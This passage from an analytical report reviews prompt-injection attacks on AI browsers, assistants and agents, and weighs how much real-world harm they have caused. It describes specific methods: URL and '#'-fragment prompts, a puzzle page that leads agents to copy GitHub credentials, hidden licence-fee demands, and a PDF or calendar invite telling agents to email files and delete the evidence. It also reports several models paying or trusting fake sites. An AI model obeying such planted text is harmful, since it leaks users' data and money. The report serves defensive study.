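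Reprompt worked similarly on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. After one click, Copilot fetched further instructions from the attacker's server, so the link revealed little about what the attacker wanted. Microsoft fixed the flaw in January 2026, and there were no reports of real attacks.

Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version, but five months later SearchLeak did. SearchLeak also started with a prompt in a URL, so the work on one product had evidently not blocked this method in the other.

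Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, warns that attackers could use the tool to create malicious AI workers, and that a single phishing link could have been enough. An agent created through AgentForger could keep working after the victim has closed the page, whereas an injected prompt often affects only the chat in which it loads. The damage would depend on which accounts the agent could use.

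Attackers can also put instructions after the # sign in a link to a legitimate site, where an AI assistant built into the browser may read them. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists this method, known as HashJack, among the ways to deliver planted text. The site's owner has little chance of detecting the instructions because they never reach the server.

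### Pages that mislead AI browsers

LayerX got six AI browsers and browser plugins to give away login credentials by presenting the theft as part of a game. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as two plus two equals five. Once the agent had accepted that wrong answers were fine, it received instructions to open another page and copy the text there.

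That page redirected to the victim's work account on GitHub, a site for storing code. The agent copied the credentials there and sent them to the attacker. None of the six products flagged this as a violation of its rules, but the "credentials" were a harmless text file that LayerX had planted for the test.

In Tenable's attack on ChatGPT, a trusted site redirected to the attacker's site. LayerX redirected the other way, from its own page to a trusted site where the victim was already logged in. Checking only the final destination against a list of trusted sites would have approved the visit. Safe Url should treat a private GitHub page as unverified, but warning about every private page would be impractical because an agent that works in a user's accounts opens them constantly.

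LayerX said OpenAI had fixed the issue in Atlas. According to LayerX, Perplexity closed the report on its Comet browser without taking action, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma didn't reply. Anthropic tried to fix the issue in its Claude extension, but LayerX said the fix didn't work.

Most of what is known about these responses comes from LayerX, so the vendors' own accounts would help. OpenAI's decision to change Atlas suggests it took the problem seriously. The demonstration shows that the attack can work on all six products, but not how often it would. Wang and colleagues' repeated trials of Atlas give a better idea of how often an attack succeeds, though they tested a different one.

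LayerX recommends that browsers ask the user before an agent reads from a logged-in account. That would have given the victim a chance to stop this attack, but it would also interrupt many ordinary tasks. SOPGuard asks only when an agent is about to write one site's data to another site, which should interrupt people less often. LayerX also wants browsers to alert the user when a page tells the agent that the usual rules no longer apply. This might catch the same trick again, but an attacker could use a different pretext.

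### How much planted text is on the web?

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, an archive that saves two to three billion public web pages each month. Google searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, but most of the matching text was harmless, and much of it came from research papers and articles on the subject. Google therefore used its Gemini model to classify each suspicious passage by purpose, and people reviewed its classifications.

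Many of the remaining pages contained pranks, such as instructions to change the AI's tone. Others had instructions meant to promote a business, add context to AI summaries or keep AI agents away. Google found a small number designed to steal data, and its example was a website author's experiment. It did not see significant use of the more advanced attacks that researchers published in 2025.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate it would roughly triple in a year. Google doesn't say how many pages the category contained, so the number could still be small even after tripling.

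Google's search also missed the places where a data thief would probably have the most success. Common Crawl doesn't include most social media and can't include private email. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak both arrived by email, so a criminal's copy of either attack would not appear in Google's figures.

A month before Google's report, Unit 42 had concluded that attackers were actively using planted text in attacks, though the most common aim in its data, at 28.6%, was only to make an AI produce irrelevant output. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2%, and attempts to get past AI content moderation 9.5%.

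Unit 42 rates severity by the action an attacker requests, not by how likely the attack is to work. It gives its top rating, "critical", to a hidden comment containing an instruction for any AI reading the page to delete its database. This would be disastrous if it worked, but an agent that reads web pages for someone usually has no database to delete, and a current model would be unlikely to follow such a crude command.

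The most serious attempt in the report is a scam advertisement for military glasses, which Unit 42 first described in December 2025. The page contained 24 prompt injection attempts, all meant to make an AI system approve the advertisement. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on an ad-checking system in real use.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers Google's findings and similar ones from the security company Forcepoint. It says the web is slowly filling up with traps for AI agents. That describes the trend fairly, but few of the traps in Google's data were built to steal anything.

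### Websites that try to make agents pay

Zscaler's July 2026 report provides the clearest evidence of attempts to profit from agents. One group of websites poses as documentation for programming tools. A coding agent that looks up a fake software library may find hidden text claiming it needs a $3 licence key to fix an error. The site accepts card payments and cryptocurrency. It shows the same offer to human visitors, so the scam can make money without agents.

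Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and tested it on the site with 26 models. The agent had no spending limit, but no real money was at risk. Four of the models paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, plus Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

The test shows only that some models would pay under those conditions, not the "measurable real-world impact" that Zscaler claims. The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet is better evidence about real victims. It had received payments, but they were larger than the amount requested on the website, so Zscaler thinks the scammers may have used the same wallet in earlier attacks. There may still have been losses from this one, because card payments would not show up in the wallet.

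The second campaign used a fake version of DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency investments. Hidden text on the site is meant to make AI assistants recommend it as the official site, so the likely victims are people who trust the recommendation. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when Zscaler also gave them the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake page. An assistant that checks several sources should therefore be safer if the real site is among them.

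The scammers designed the pages in both campaigns to rank highly in search results. Safe Url would not help much against these pages, for the same reasons as with the fake refrigerator shop in Li and colleagues' test.

The reports from Zscaler and Unit 42 partly describe the same operation, which had started by March at the latest. Both include a website that poses as a running blog and tries to make agents buy shoes, and Zscaler links that site to the scammers behind the fake programming tools. Counting the two companies' findings as separate campaigns would therefore overestimate how many criminals are trying this.

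### Prompt injection tools for sale

Criminals can now buy tools for these attacks. The email security company Proofpoint reported in July 2026 that it had seen such tools advertised on underground forums. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that subscriptions start at around $150 a month and that the tools generate malicious emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages.

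The samples Proofpoint saw were designed to steal data. One PDF contained instructions for an AI agent to stop its task and email spreadsheets to the attacker. A calendar invitation contained instructions for the agent to upload information and then delete the evidence. Some assistants summarise new invitations automatically, so the attack might work without the recipient doing anything.

An advertisement doesn't prove that the product works. Proofpoint calls the methods "still experimental", and Tarre reports that it is still unclear how consistently agents will follow the hidden instructions. At $150 a month, though, the product might be worth buying even with a low success rate.

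Yaniv Miron, a threat researcher at Proofpoint, said the vast majority of reporting on prompt injection so far had come from research and speculation, not from observed attacks. Miron expects this to change and warned companies not to become complacent. Miron's statement is more credible because Proofpoint sells protection against such attacks and has little reason to play down how common they are.

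Criminals can also target people instead. Proofpoint says attackers still rely heavily on established ways of doing this because they work. A criminal who can get a password with an ordinary phishing email gains little from a tool that might not fool an AI agent. That could change as companies give agents more access and employees get better at recognising phishing.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, a guide dated 5 November, Underhill (2026) says that Proofpoint had not established that criminals were using these attacks widely.

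### Did anyone steal data with ZombieAgent?

One source does report thefts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* says that OpenAI patched the flaw in December 2025, "but incidents of data theft had already occurred".

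The entry names no victim and gives no evidence of a theft. It credits Radware's researchers with discovering the flaw. Radware presents ZombieAgent as a research finding that it reported to OpenAI, not as an attack it caught criminals using.

The entry is labeled as written by an AI system. Radware's demonstrations got ChatGPT to send data out, so the system may have misclassified a description of a working attack as news of a crime. The monitor distinguishes between incidents, in which harm has occurred, and hazards, in which it could occur. On the evidence available, ZombieAgent is a hazard.

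The monitor has made similar mistakes elsewhere. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) treats SearchLeak as having directly caused harm, although ThaiCERT says there were no reports of exploitation. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) says the campaigns Zscaler found caused financial losses, but Zscaler did not report any.

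All three errors make the problem look worse than the evidence shows, so a count of incidents from this monitor could be much too high. The OECD does warn readers not to report the monitor's contents as its official views.

Still, the lack of known victims is weaker evidence here than for most crimes, because people notice missing money but may never find out that someone has copied their email. OpenAI could look for victims by searching its records for requests that match the attack. Microsoft said that EchoLeak had affected no customers, and a similar statement from OpenAI about ZombieAgent would be stronger evidence than anything outsiders can infer.
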